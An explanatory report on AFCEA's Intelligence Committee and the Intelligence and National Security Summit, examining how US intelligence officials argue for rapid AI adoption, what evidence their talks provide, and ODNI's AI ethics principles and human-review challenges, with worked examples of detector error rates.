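# AFCEA's Intelligence Committee, the Intelligence and National Security Summit and AI

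## What the committee and the summit are, and who speaks there

AFCEA's Intelligence Committee is a volunteer group of current and former US intelligence professionals that arranges meetings between the country's intelligence agencies and their suppliers. It is part of AFCEA International, originally the Armed Forces Communications and Electronics Association. AFCEA and another association, the Intelligence and National Security Alliance (INSA), hold the annual Intelligence and National Security Summit in the Washington area, where senior intelligence officials speak in unclassified sessions to other officials, contractors, academics and reporters. Much of the program now involves artificial intelligence (AI). Speakers argue for adopting it quickly, holding it to ethics principles and human review, and staying ahead of adversaries who use it. The value of their talks as evidence depends a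 good deal on who arranges them, who pays and who asks the questions.

### The agencies and the two associations

The intelligence community (IC) is the collective name for the US government's intelligence organizations. The official list, ODNI's *Members of the IC*, has 18 of them, down to the intelligence arms of the Coast Guard and the Treasury. Six come up again and again at the summit:

- The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates the others.
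- The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) runs human sources and analyzes intelligence for senior policymakers.
- The National Security Agency (NSA) collects foreign signals intelligence and protects US government information systems.
- The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) produces intelligence on foreign militaries.
- The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) turns imagery and mapping data into intelligence.
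- The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) designs, builds and operates spy satellites.

The NSA, DIA, NGA and NRO are all part of the Defense Department (Congressional Research Service, 2026), so generals and admirals fill much of the summit's program. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence (DNI), heads ODNI and also took over the White House's AI portfolio in October 2026 (DiMolfetta, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, 2026).

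AFCEA was founded in 1946 and has 30,000 individual members, 1,700 corporate members and 140 chapters. It is a nonprofit under section 501(c)(6) of the tax code, which covers business leagues and professional associations rather than charities. INSA grew out of the Security Affairs Support Association. The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, has put INSA's membership at more than 160 industry, academic and former government leaders.

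### The committee

AFCEA set up its intelligence arm in 1981, according to AFCEA's *Intelligence* page, and the committee coordinates that arm's work. Its members plan symposia, prepare and review white papers and course material, give annual awards, recruit for AFCEA inside the agencies, and suggest articles and interviews to SIGNAL, the association's magazine. They must be US citizens, know from experience how the intelligence community works, and hold a TS/SI/TK clearance, which is top secret with added access to signals intelligence and satellite reconnaissance.

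Bob Noonan, a retired Army lieutenant general who chaired the committee in 2021, told AFCEA's magazine that classified events set it apart from similar committees elsewhere. At its industry days, the intelligence chiefs of the military services meet companies in a cleared room and describe their current requirements, system architectures and plans, which gives the companies a fair idea of what the services want. Volunteers choose the topics, book the speakers and moderate the panels. Noonan acknowledged that such groups tend "to pick their old buddies from their old organizations," and said he wanted people who would challenge the group a little.

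The other big classified event is the Spring Intelligence Symposium, which held its 42nd edition in 2024, according to AFCEA's *2024 Spring Intelligence Symposium*. In April 2026 it met at NGA's campus in Springfield, Virginia, with AI in its title and a panel on data and AI subtitled "From advantage to dependency." Officials got in free and industry members paid $535, according to GovEvents' *AFCEA Spring Intelligence Symposium*. AFCEA's *Sponsorship Opportunities* page offers sponsors "brand visibility with top public and private sector leaders," and eventPower, the events contractor, says they also receive a list of attendees who agreed to be on it. Officials speak at the symposium behind closed doors, so the summit is where outsiders can hear them.

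The committee used to write policy papers as well. AFCEA's *Strengthening our Nation’s Intelligence Community* (2005), the fourth in a series, made recommendations to the DNI, a post Congress had created the year before. The committee sent it to speakers and panelists before the first symposium that AFCEA and INSA sponsored together, hoping to frame the discussion. It recommended one information architecture across all the agencies, a board under ODNI's science and technology director to review research priorities, and joint task forces that would draw on several agencies for a single mission. Its guiding idea was to treat companies and universities as "members intrinsic to the Community and not just as its partners," and it cited the Manhattan Project and the nuclear submarine program as precedents.

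This was partly a request from suppliers for a place inside government. But the paper also called for the government to strengthen its own corps of engineers and acquisition staff, under an ODNI office able to oversee large programs. That suggests selling more was not the suppliers' only aim. A search found no committee paper on AI.

In November 2026 the roster on AFCEA's *Intelligence Committee* page had 49 industry members and eight government liaisons. The chair, Lewis Shepherd, is chief technology officer for the public sector at Broadcom, which makes chips and business software. Several members work for firms with a direct stake in how fast the agencies take up AI:

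| Member | Employer | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Charles Cleveland | Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to the military | Senior counselor |
| Molly Just-Behr | Databricks, a data and AI platform company | Global head of public sector |
| Brian Drake | Accrete AI, an AI company | Federal chief technology officer |
| Sean Gallagher | In-Q-Tel, the nonprofit investor that the CIA helped to found | Vice president, intelligence community support |

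"Industry" here also includes a few university researchers and many independent consultants. The liaisons include DIA's deputy chief information officer, the national intelligence officer for science and technology, and officials from the NRO and the Space Force. They also include James Clapper, DNI from 2010 to 2017, who serves ex officio.

AFCEA describes its intelligence arm as an "outside unbiased source" to which agencies can turn for an industry perspective, and in the same sentence promises industry "an influential voice with the intelligence community." These two offers are in tension. An association of 1,700 companies can be neutral between Palantir and its rivals, which may be all the phrase means, but it is much harder to see how it could be neutral on whether the agencies should buy more commercial technology. AFCEA also says that it does not lobby, and that this makes for a more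 open forum. It may well not lobby in the narrow sense of pressing Congress on bills, but the 2005 paper pressed the DNI for specific changes. Companies can also reach officials at the summit without a lobbyist. In 2026, Palantir's Cleveland shared a panel there with the CIA's chief procurement officer.

There is still a good case for such a meeting place. Agencies keep many of their needs secret, and much of the AI they want comes from companies that developed outside the defense industry. Firms that cannot find out what an agency needs will build the wrong thing or stay away. If the agency hears only from its existing contractors, it will probably keep buying from them. An association can bring many firms together to hear the same briefing, which seems fairer than a series of private meetings. Noonan wanted small businesses and start-ups to be included.

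But the Spring Symposium requires active, final clearances at all three levels, according to AFCEA's *Registration* page, and a start-up new to government work is unlikely to have anyone who holds them. The unclassified summit is easier for such a firm to get into.

### The summit

The first summit, which DIA (2014) called "inaugural," took place on September 18 and 19, 2014, at a Washington hotel. That date is consistent with the hosts' numbering of the 2026 event as the 13th. The summit replaced two separate gatherings, AFCEA's Fall Intelligence Symposium and INSA's IC Summit, according to Middlebury's *Intelligence and National Security Summit, Washington, D.C*. The jointly sponsored symposium of 2005 was therefore a forerunner.

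In PR Newswire's *Inaugural Intelligence & National Security Summit features U.S. Intelligence Community leaders* (2014), a year after the leaks of NSA documents, the hosts promised greater transparency about the IC. Clapper opened the event. He had been president of INSA's predecessor in the 1990s and had tried and failed to bring the two associations together. In *Remarks as Delivered by The Honorable James R. Clapper* (2014), he launched a new National Intelligence Strategy, and a year later he used the summit to present a set of transparency principles. In *U.S. Intelligence as a Pillar of Stability during Transition* (2016), he called the summit "a very useful forum to convey messages."

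The summit has grown since then. Organizers expected 1,200 people in 2014, according to GovEvents' listing for that year, *Intelligence and National Security Summit*. More than 2,000 attended in 2024, according to INSA's *2024 Intelligence and National Security Summit* (2024), and INSA (2025) reported more than 2,100 the next year. The hosts advertised more than 2,000 attendees for 2026.

Industry pays for the summit, and the officials it comes to hear now attend free. In 2014 officials paid $50 and members of the two associations $595. For 2026, GovEvents lists free admission for officials, $900 for industry members, $975 for non-members and $50 for students. Companies can also sponsor the event or take a kiosk in the exhibit hall, which in 2026 stayed open until 7 p.m. on the first day, according to eventPower. At kiosk 72 the database firm Neo4j offered to show how its product makes intelligence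 out of "complex, siloed datasets," according to its notice, *2026 Intelligence & National Security Summit*. The hosts say that registration and sponsorship money also supports the associations' work during the rest of the year.

The program has kept roughly the same shape for years. INSA (2026) lists five plenaries and six breakout sessions for the latest edition, plus short "lightning rounds" and a career fair. A plenary is either a conversation between one official and a moderator or a panel of agency leaders. In most breakouts, officials, company executives and the occasional academic discuss a narrower subject, such as buying faster or moving to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. In 2018 the hosts added a third day at the top-secret level (AFCEA and INSA, *Hear from Key Leadership at the 2018 Intelligence & National Security Summit*). Noonan said his committee usually ran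 that part.

The summit has no open call for speakers, but the press can attend. Under the 2018 rules in AFCEA and INSA's *Media Registration*, open sessions were on the record and credentialed reporters got in free, though the hosts could refuse or revoke credentials and bar recording in any session. INSA's list of coverage for 2026 has 25 articles. Most come from trade and defense outlets with no tie to the hosts, but eight are from AFCEA's own magazine and one is from the NRO.

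The moderators have varied more than the format. According to *Transcript of Remarks by Admiral Michael S. Rogers* (2014), the journalist Kimberly Dozier moderated the panel of agency heads at the first summit. In 2024 Julian Barnes, who covers intelligence for the *New York Times*, moderated a panel of the directors of the NSA, NRO and NGA and the deputy directors of the CIA and FBI. In 2025 three of the five plenaries had moderators from outside the two associations' leadership, although one of these moderators came from In-Q-Tel, which has a seat on AFCEA's committee.

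In 2026 the hosts moderated all five sessions themselves. Shepherd moderated the opening session. Two other committee members, the retired generals Scott Berrier of Booz Allen Hamilton and Robert Ashley, moderated the military services' panel and the closing session on AI. INSA's president, Suzanne Wilson Heckenberg, and its chairwoman, Letitia Long, moderated the other two. All of them know the subject well; Long had sat on Dozier's panel in 2014 as director of NGA. But a moderator from a host association has reason to keep the agencies willing to come back, and so has more to lose than a newspaper reporter by pressing an awkward point.

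Some speakers also move from government to industry. Frank Whitworth spoke in 2024 and 2025 as director of NGA, and by November 2026 he was president of Satellogic, a satellite-imagery company, and a member of the committee. Ron Carback appeared in 2014 as a DIA cyber official and in 2026 moderated the panel on acquisition as a vice president of the contractor CACI. Such careers are common in Washington and bring expertise to the summit, but they also mean that an official who speaks for an agency may soon be selling to it.

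The speakers have become slightly less senior. The DNI, the FBI director and the heads of the CIA and NSA were all listed as speakers in 2014, and DNI Avril Haines opened the 2024 summit. In 2026 DIA sent its director, but the NSA and NRO sent deputies, NGA sent its director of strategic initiatives and the CIA sent its procurement chief. INSA's account does not list the DNI among the speakers.

### What a talk can establish

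A summit talk is good evidence of an agency's stated priorities and of what it wants companies to build. Clapper, for example, held up a printed copy of his 2014 strategy, which was official policy. Requests to suppliers are also worth taking seriously, because firms may spend money in response and reporters write them down. When the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, used the 2026 summit to ask for access to commercial AI models, he publicly revealed something about the agency's aims.

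Officials speaking in an unclassified setting usually cannot say how well a classified tool works, because they cannot give its error rate or describe the cases in which it failed. Clapper told the 2014 audience about his own trouble in such a setting. Critics had accused him of lying to Congress, and he said he had made a mistake when answering a question about a classified program on the spot, in an unclassified hearing. Many of them never accepted that explanation. Either way, the country's most senior intelligence official gave the public a wrong answer, and the public learned it was wrong only through a leak.

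Even the numbers that speakers offer are hard to use. INSA's summary of the 2026 panel on acquisition mentions the CIA's work to cut its purchasing time to about six months, but doesn't give a starting figure or specify which purchases count. The figure may be accurate, but an outsider can't check it. Admissions of trouble are more useful. Breaking Defense, a trade outlet, reported that officials at the same summit conceded that the Space Force was struggling to integrate commercial space data, and an official has little to gain from saying so in front of the companies that sell it. INSA's list of speakers for the 2026 plenaries and breakouts includes no inspectors general, congressional auditors or representatives of civil liberties groups, all of whom publish findings that agencies seldom volunteer.

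## The case for adopting AI quickly in intelligence work

Officials who speak at the summit argue that their agencies collect more than people can read, and that AI can sort the material and flag anything unusual. They say when agencies adopt AI slowly, people make decisions without intelligence the government already holds. The problem they describe is real, but it is harder to judge how far AI has solved it, because most of the figures they give count users or targets rather than measure whether intelligence has improved.

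### More data than people can read

At the 2025 summit, NRO director Chris Scolese argued that his agency needs AI to manage its growing number of satellites. The NRO had launched more than 200 in 24 to 30 months, according to Breaking Defense's *NRO needs AI to manage more than 200 (and counting) satellites* (2025). Operators on the ground have traditionally commanded each satellite separately, which doesn't work well for hundreds of them. Scolese wants a user to be able to ask in plain English how many ships are in the Taiwan Strait. Software would then choose the satellites, point their sensors at the right moments and combine the results into one report. In a statement the next spring, the NRO (2026) went further and said the growth in satellites was more than human operators could effectively manage.

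Scolese was describing two jobs. The first is scheduling which satellite looks where and when. Operators can easily check whether a sensor pointed at the right patch of sea, and a mistake wastes a satellite pass. The second job, interpreting the pictures, is harder because different sensors capture the same place from different angles at different times, and a mistake can mean reporting a ship that isn't there. Scolese asked the contractors in the room for help with this second job.

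The agency created some of this volume by launching so many satellites. It did so because more satellites let it look at a target again sooner, as the NRO (2025) explained in its account of the talk, and because losing one does less damage.

The NSA has had the same trouble for much longer. "Volume has always been a problem," David Imbordino, the head of its cybersecurity directorate, said at a separate conference in September 2026. In Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*, he described using AI to triage far more material and to compare scattered pieces of information, which now takes analysts days or weeks.

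Suppose such a system screens a million intercepted messages, of which 100 matter. If it catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest, analysts have about 10,100 messages to read instead of a million. Only 90 of the flagged messages matter, and nobody plans to read the ten important ones that the system missed. Whether the smaller workload justifies those misses depends on both the catch rate and the false alarm rate, and Imbordino gave neither.

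The other half of the argument is about time. Greg Ryckman, special adviser to DIA's director, opened the 2026 summit by warning that intelligence has less and less time to affect a decision. He said in AFCEA's *Increasing the Pace and Agility of Intelligence* that this is partly because long-range weapons mean commanders need information precise enough for targeting much earlier. Intelligence therefore has to be "fast enough to be relevant" and still accurate. Maj. Gen. Robert Kinney, DIA's chief AI officer, similarly said on a U.S. Army War College podcast, *Modernizing the DIA with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that the whole purpose is to make decisions faster than adversaries who are trying to do the same.

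I think the best case for adopting AI quickly is that an intercept has no value if nobody reads it, and a correct report has very little if it arrives after the decision. Agencies can count a new tool's errors, but they rarely learn which warnings they missed because they didn't use it, so a cautious agency may look safer than it is.

The same blindness affects AI, however, since an analyst who never sees the messages a system ranked low cannot tell what it got wrong.

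The most ambitious version of the data argument comes from the CIA's own journal. For more than 80 years, US agencies have followed the intelligence cycle, a sequence of collection, processing, analysis and dissemination. In *Emergent Intelligence*, Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen (2025) argue that this cycle cannot cope with today's volume and pace. They propose replacing it with teams of officers and AI systems that do all four steps at once and share what they learn as they go. They acknowledge that this relies on substantial advances in AI, and they report no trial of it. One is a former member of CIA staff and two are still serving, and all three were writing in a personal capacity.

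### What the agencies are building

When Kinney took over DIA's AI work, he found a number of unconnected projects. DIA gave a team of 25 people a year to fix this, according to Breaking Defense's *DIA centralizes AI efforts with Digital Modernization Accelerator*. The team used a faster type of contract that the agency had neglected for years, and its latest deal took 40 days from first request for information to award.

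The best-known product of that year is ChatDIA, a chatbot on the network that carries top-secret intelligence. Kinney called it the first of its kind there. DIA released it on a small scale in the fall of 2025 and more widely that December. In August 2026 he told the summit that his staff were in the middle of a 90-day sprint to build an AI platform for the whole agency, with ChatDIA as the way in, as AFCEA's *DOW, DIA Stress and Invest in AI Needs for the Future* recounts. (DOW is the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.)

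A chatbot is of limited use to an analyst if it cannot reach the agency's files, so DIA plans to connect some of its older datasets through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI applications to outside data and software. Without a standard, engineers may have to build a separate link between every AI tool and every database, so five tools and 20 databases could need 100 links. With a standard, engineers connect each tool and each database to it once, for a total of 25 connections. The AI company Anthropic created MCP and has since donated it to a fund under the Linux Foundation (*Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation*). DIA can use MCP with other companies' models. However, connecting an old dataset does not correct any errors in it, and the agency still has to decide which users may see which data.

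Kinney next plans to build agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence. In DefenseScoop's *DIA's artificial intelligence chief envisions 'agent-to-agents' interactions that support military operations* (2026), he gave himself about a year to build the first ones and two to five years to build agents that work with one another. An agent that manages collection might then work directly with agents for operations or supplies.

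GenAI.mil, one of the Pentagon's two large AI systems, gives staff commercial chatbots for everyday tasks. It opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini cleared for controlled unclassified information, a level below classified material, according to the Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, counted 80,000 AI users that month and 1.5 million by June, DefenseScoop (2026) reported. By the end of August, when ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini, the figure was 1.7 million out of a workforce of about 3 million, according to Fortune (2026). Adoption has been fast, but these figures are mostly evidence about office work, and they do not separate people who rely on the tool every day from those who tried it once.

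The Maven Smart System is much closer to intelligence work. Palantir built it to combine data and intelligence from many sources for commanders and to speed up the choice of targets. A Pentagon official said the number of users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). He attributed the growth to demand from people who had seen the system work. Demand was probably part of the reason, but in March the deputy defense secretary had also ordered the services to make Maven a permanent program.

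Computing power limits the speed of AI adoption. The Pentagon cannot train a model on classified data in an ordinary commercial data center, and officials have asked Congress to fund government-owned data centers under the name AI Arsenal.

### Stanley's target figures

The Army teaches that one fire support coordination cell, a team that matches targets to weapons, can handle 13 to 14 targets a day. At the 2026 summit, Cameron Stanley, then the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, whose office oversees Maven, said the military was handling "more than 1,000 a day" in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 US campaign against Iran. He then gave the total as 13,000 over 38 days.

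Those two figures don't match. A total of 13,000 targets over 38 days averages about 342 a day, roughly a third of the first figure he gave. The campaign may well have passed 1,000 on its busiest days. Its average was about 25 times the single cell's rate, while "more than 1,000" a day would be over 70 times that rate.

Even the factor of 25 comes from comparing one Army team's output with the total for a whole campaign, which The Cipher Brief describes as an air campaign. About 25 such teams, working at the rate the Army teaches, would reach 342 targets a day without new software. A fairer baseline would be an earlier air campaign of similar size, adjusted for the number of aircraft, the supply of weapons and how many targets planners had prepared beforehand.

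Some of the gain may come from reorganization, which makes AI's share even harder to work out. Stanley credited people who dropped the standard doctrine and used digital tools in new ways. When he repeated the total in September, he again praised operators for rebuilding their procedures around the software.

The figures also leave out accuracy. If planners misidentified a hypothetical 2 percent of 13,000 targets, the result would be 260 wrong strikes, and working faster at the same error rate would only produce them sooner. Maven may still have helped, since software that puts many sources on one screen quite plausibly saves a targeting team hours. Stanley also said of the department as a whole that it was "absolutely terrifying how far we have to go."

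Outsiders can now learn less about the program. The Pentagon renamed Stanley's office the Super Intelligence Office and removed most of its leaders' names from its website. In November its spokespeople would not confirm who was running Maven, according to Vincent (2026) in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*.

### Better analysis, or one faster step

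A contributor to The Cipher Brief who favors adoption writes that an analyst may now get machine-generated connections between reports in seconds, then wait hours or days for other agencies to comment, someone to check the sources and a manager to approve the result. Faster collection can lengthen the wait by adding more material to the same queue.

Suppose a report takes 30 hours, six for searching and drafting and 24 for everything else. If AI makes the searching and drafting ten times faster, the total falls to 24.6 hours, a saving of 18 percent. Even if AI did both instantly, the report would still take 24 hours.

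Ryckman, of DIA, made a similar point. He told the summit that many of the obstacles now lie in business processes and organizational culture, and that more technology does not automatically produce better intelligence (ClearanceJobs, 2026). Systems that frame a question differently can return conflicting answers, leaving the decision-maker more confused. He wanted agencies to revisit the reason for each rule and keep what still matters.

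That supports reform as much as it supports buying AI, and the two can conflict. Some of the delay is waste, but some is time in which another agency points out that its own source contradicts the draft. An agency that cuts this step to keep up with its software loses a check on that software.

The Cipher Brief's contributor sees the clearest gains in imagery, intercepted communications and public sources, where data is plentiful and results are easier to measure. The NSA, for example, automates speaker identification and translation in more than 90 languages. Working faster can itself improve intelligence here, because a rough translation of a message that no linguist would have reached is better than none. The contributor expects slower progress in running human sources and in rigorous analysis. It may take years to learn whether an assessment of a foreign leader's intentions was right,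 and fluent drafting is little evidence that it was.

The article calls some of these gains measurable but gives no error rates or before-and-after times, so it is informed opinion rather than a test. Agencies could test the gains by giving the same questions to analysts with and without a tool, timing the whole process through to delivery, and scoring the answers once the outcomes are known. The results might have to stay classified, but the public would learn more from a summary of the method and the overall scores than from another user count.

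### Access to "all the models"

"We want access to all the models," Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said at the 2026 summit. He did not name the companies the agency was talking to or the models it already used. As Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* points out, "access" could mean several arrangements:

- The NSA could use a model through a service that the company controls. It would get updates quickly, but the company could change or withdraw the model.
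- It could run a version inside a government system, which gives it more control over data and timing.
- It could receive a model only to test the security of classified networks, which would not put it on analysts' desks.

President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the NSA a formal role in assessing AI models. The order requires agencies to develop classified tests of how well models can hack, and the NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model." A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Developers may then voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this arrangement as the basis for a mandatory license. Because the order deals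 with cybersecurity, it would not by itself supply analysts with a model for daily use.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued the same month, addresses that. National security agencies must form "deep, proactive partnerships with industry" and make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff without delay. They had 120 days to change their purchasing rules so they could quickly bring in models from several suppliers. They must also ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can disable a system they depend on or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The directive also gave the NSA and the DNI 120 days to submit standard methods for evaluating AI.

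### When access stops

The NSA lost some of its access to Anthropic's models that same month. The administration imposed export controls on Anthropic, citing national security, and the company pulled back its most advanced models. Some NSA analysts learned that they would lose Mythos 5, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, though the agency may have kept earlier versions. The NSA had been using Mythos models experimentally to test the defenses of US military networks and look for weaknesses in foreign ones. The administration later lifted the restrictions. A contract that stops a supplier from switching off its model would not have prevented the interruption, because the government caused it.

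The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over how the military could use the company's model, Claude. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract in July 2025 and wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts what followed, based on the court's opinion. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept that term, and it refused. In early March he declared the use of Claude a supply chain risk, and the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

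The Pentagon's case rests on its fear that Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform tasks the department considered both authorized and necessary. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington found that fear reasonable and sided with the department 2–1 (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The concern makes sense for anyone planning an operation that depends on a commercial model.

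Anthropic's case is that a company may decline to sell for certain uses without the government blacklisting it. In August a federal judge in California found a parallel designation unlawful, ruling that the Pentagon had punished the company for criticizing its views on AI. Anthropic has asked the Washington court to reconsider, arguing in Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The full court will probably rehear the case, in the view of Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

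The NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, has exceptions that let it work with Anthropic, according to Defense One. That suggests that the agency values Anthropic's model highly and that the dispute conflicts with Kosiba's wish to have all the models. Using several suppliers is the obvious protection against losing one, and GenAI.mil now has three. But an agency that switches models needs time to test the new one and learn what mistakes it makes. Maven also depends on Palantir's software, whichever models run inside it.

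## The case for ethics principles and human review

At the 2017 summit, Dawn Meyerriecks, then the CIA's deputy director for science and technology, said her agency had 137 AI pilot projects. Some labeled objects in video so that analysts could focus on what mattered, and others looked for correlations that might predict an event such as a North Korean launch. But Nextgov's *What the CIA’s Tech Director Wants from AI* quoted her as saying she could not give leaders a recommendation based on "a process that no one understands."

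Meyerriecks worried less about Russia or China pulling ahead in AI than about American leaders refusing to believe an assessment that came partly from a machine. If the CIA knew what a system's confidence was based on, it would also know what to collect next to raise that confidence. According to Defense Daily, she expected developers to make AI systems transparent because medicine and law needed this too.

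AI companies concede that nobody can yet reliably look inside a model at work and check that it is reasoning correctly, as Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* (2026) points out. Intelligence agencies have adopted chatbots anyway, so they now rely heavily on people to check the models' output.

### Why a conclusion needs its evidence

Intelligence Community Directive 203 sets the standards for written analysis, and Directive 206 covers sourcing. Together they require analysts to record where each claim came from, describe how credible the source is, and separate what they know from what they infer. A reader should be able to find the sources and check them.

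Suppose a report warns that a country will probably test a missile this month. The warning might rest on a photograph of a rocket on its pad, one informant with a poor record, or an analyst's guess based on past years. A president would want to know which. If three reports all rely on the same informant, only the source notes will show it. In C4ISRNET's *Intel community releases framework for ethically using artificial intelligence* (2020), Ben Huebner, then ODNI's civil liberties protection officer, said that when a cabinet member asks "How do we know that?", a briefer can never reply "that's kind of what the algorithm is telling us."

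Just Security doubts that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can meet these standards. These models generate answers from statistical patterns in an enormous body of training text, so nobody can reliably trace a statement to its source. They may also answer the same question differently the next time.

That objection is strong against a chatbot that answers from memory. It is weaker against a system that retrieves agency reports and then cites them, because an analyst can open the cited report without knowing how the model found it. Nobody can inspect an analyst's thinking either, so the directives require evidence that someone else can check. Just Security accepts that retrieval might help, but calls it unproven in this setting and notes that the government has not disclosed whether it uses retrieval.

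Citations help less with forecasts, because a model can cite genuine reports and still draw a bad inference from them. If it flags someone as a threat and no attack follows, the agency cannot tell whether the model was wrong or something else stopped the attack.

### ODNI's principles and framework

ODNI released six ethics principles and a companion guide, the ethics framework, on July 23, 2020. Data scientists and privacy and civil liberties officers from the agencies worked on the framework, according to ODNI's *Intelligence Community Releases Artificial Intelligence Principles and Framework* (2020), and John Ratcliffe, then the DNI, approved both documents. They are government documents, and neither AFCEA nor INSA wrote them. In ODNI's *Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics for the Intelligence Community*, the agencies make these commitments:

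- **Respect the law and act with integrity.** They will comply with the law and protect privacy, civil rights and civil liberties.
- **Transparent and accountable.** They will be as open about their AI as security allows, and will identify who is responsible for it.
- **Objective and equitable.** They will look for bias and reduce it.
- **Human-centered development and use.** They will apply human judgment, especially where an action could deprive people of constitutional rights.
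- **Secure and resilient.** They will make AI as reliable and accurate as they can and limit an adversary's chances to influence it.
- **Informed by science and technology.** They will draw on outside research and good practice.

The principles do not "modify or supersede" any law, executive order or policy. ODNI describes them as general norms for agencies to follow when they apply those rules. So an agency cannot cite the principles to excuse an unlawful search, and a lawful use of AI can still fail to meet them.

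The framework turns these norms into questions for staff who buy, build or use AI. ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community* (2020) covers ten areas:

| Area | One of its questions, in short |
|---|---|
| Goals and risks | Could a method without AI do this at lower risk? |
| Law and policy | What restrictions apply to the data? |
| Human judgment and accountability | Who is the accountable human, and does that person know it? |
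| Undesired bias and objectivity | Do the data represent the intended setting? |
| Testing | What is the least we must know before we approve this AI? |
| Versions | Can an auditor tell which version was in use at a given moment? |
| Documentation | What did the designers not intend it for? |
| Explainability | How would we answer "How do you know this?" |
| Periodic review | How much decline in performance will we accept? |
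| Stewardship | Who can limit the AI or stop it? |

The framework is "not a checklist," and ODNI accepts that some of it may not apply in a given case. Only a few passages are firmer. For example, staff must test every system for accuracy before deploying it, though they decide how accurate it must be. ODNI also distinguishes undesired bias from bias that agencies build in deliberately, such as a filter that favors foreign targets and screens out information about Americans.

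This looseness can reasonably be defended because the same guide has to cover a tool that sorts travel receipts and one that helps identify a missile site. A single fixed standard would be too strict for the first or too lax for the second. Dean Souleles, who founded ODNI's AI innovation hub, said at the release that it was too early for a long list of dos and don'ts. Huebner told reporters to expect further versions, but in April 2026 ODNI's website still carried version 1.0.

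### A hypothetical launcher detector

In a hypothetical example, an agency builds a detector to find missile launchers in satellite pictures. The agency cuts the pictures into 100,000 tiles, of which 100 show a launcher. The detector finds 95 of them, but it also wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 99,900 tiles, which makes 999 false alarms. Only about 9 percent of its 1,094 alerts are right.

The detector sorts 98,996 of the 100,000 tiles correctly, an accuracy of 99 percent. But a detector that never flagged anything would be 99.9 percent accurate and find no launchers. This is why ODNI asks staff which measure suits the task, and mentions precision and recall as well as accuracy. Here precision, the share of alerts that are right, is 9 percent, and recall, the share of launchers found, is 95 percent.

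Engineers can usually reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. Suppose a stricter setting finds only 80 launchers but wrongly flags just 0.1 percent of the empty tiles. It produces about 100 false alarms, and 44 percent of its alerts are right. An analyst watching for signs of an attack would probably prefer the first setting, which misses five launchers instead of 20, while an officer choosing targets might well prefer the second. Engineers cannot settle this alone, and ODNI wants the people who run the mission and use the results to weigh the risks of both kinds of error.

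With the first setting, a human reviewer has to check 1,094 tiles instead of 100,000. At a minute each, that is about 18 hours of work. If a commander needs the answer in three hours, the reviewer has ten seconds per tile. Suppose that at this speed she rejects 90 percent of the false alarms and confirms 90 of the 95 real launchers. She then reports about 190 launchers, and more than half of them (100) do not exist, even though she checked every alert.

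She would have to check unflagged tiles at random to find the five launchers that the detector missed, and each launcher would take nearly 20,000 tiles on average. It would be less work for the agency to slip in tiles that it knows contain launchers and count how many the detector misses.

A reviewer may start to dismiss real alerts when ten out of eleven are false, and may stop looking closely if engineers improve the detector until it is nearly always right. Just Security cites studies of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, and suggests that a language model's confident prose may make it worse. ODNI raised part of this problem in 2020 when it asked whether introducing an accountable human could itself produce confirmation bias. Having a second reviewer judge the tile without knowing that the detector flagged it would help but take more time. The Cipher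 Brief's *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform* treats the tension between timeliness and rigor as unavoidable and as something for analysts and their managers to handle case by case.

The questions on accountability apply here too. Before it deploys the detector, the agency should name the responsible person, tell her she is responsible, and decide what she needs to know about the detector's errors. Otherwise the reviewer may assume that the engineers have vouched for the detector, while the engineers assume that the reviewer will catch its mistakes.

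### NGA's standards and the wait for approval

NGA went further than general principles in 2024, when its director, Frank Whitworth, announced a pilot program to test the AI models that analyze imagery against a common standard. He told reporters that a model has to identify objects correctly because a mistake might mean "some sort of an apology on behalf of our nation," according to DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation*. At the 2025 summit, he said NGA had created a post of director for AI standards. He wanted no "hobby shops," and models with reliable training data and tested processes that respect the laws of armed conflict.

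A US government system needs a formal security approval, called an authority to operate (ATO), before anyone uses it. In the same talk, Whitworth worried about delay and said he did not want a similar process for AI "where everyone sits and waits," according to AFCEA's *Terabytes From Space* (2025). ExecutiveGov's *NGA Developing AI Standards to Manage Growing Space Data* (2025) reported that NGA would instead train the military commands and services to accredit models themselves.

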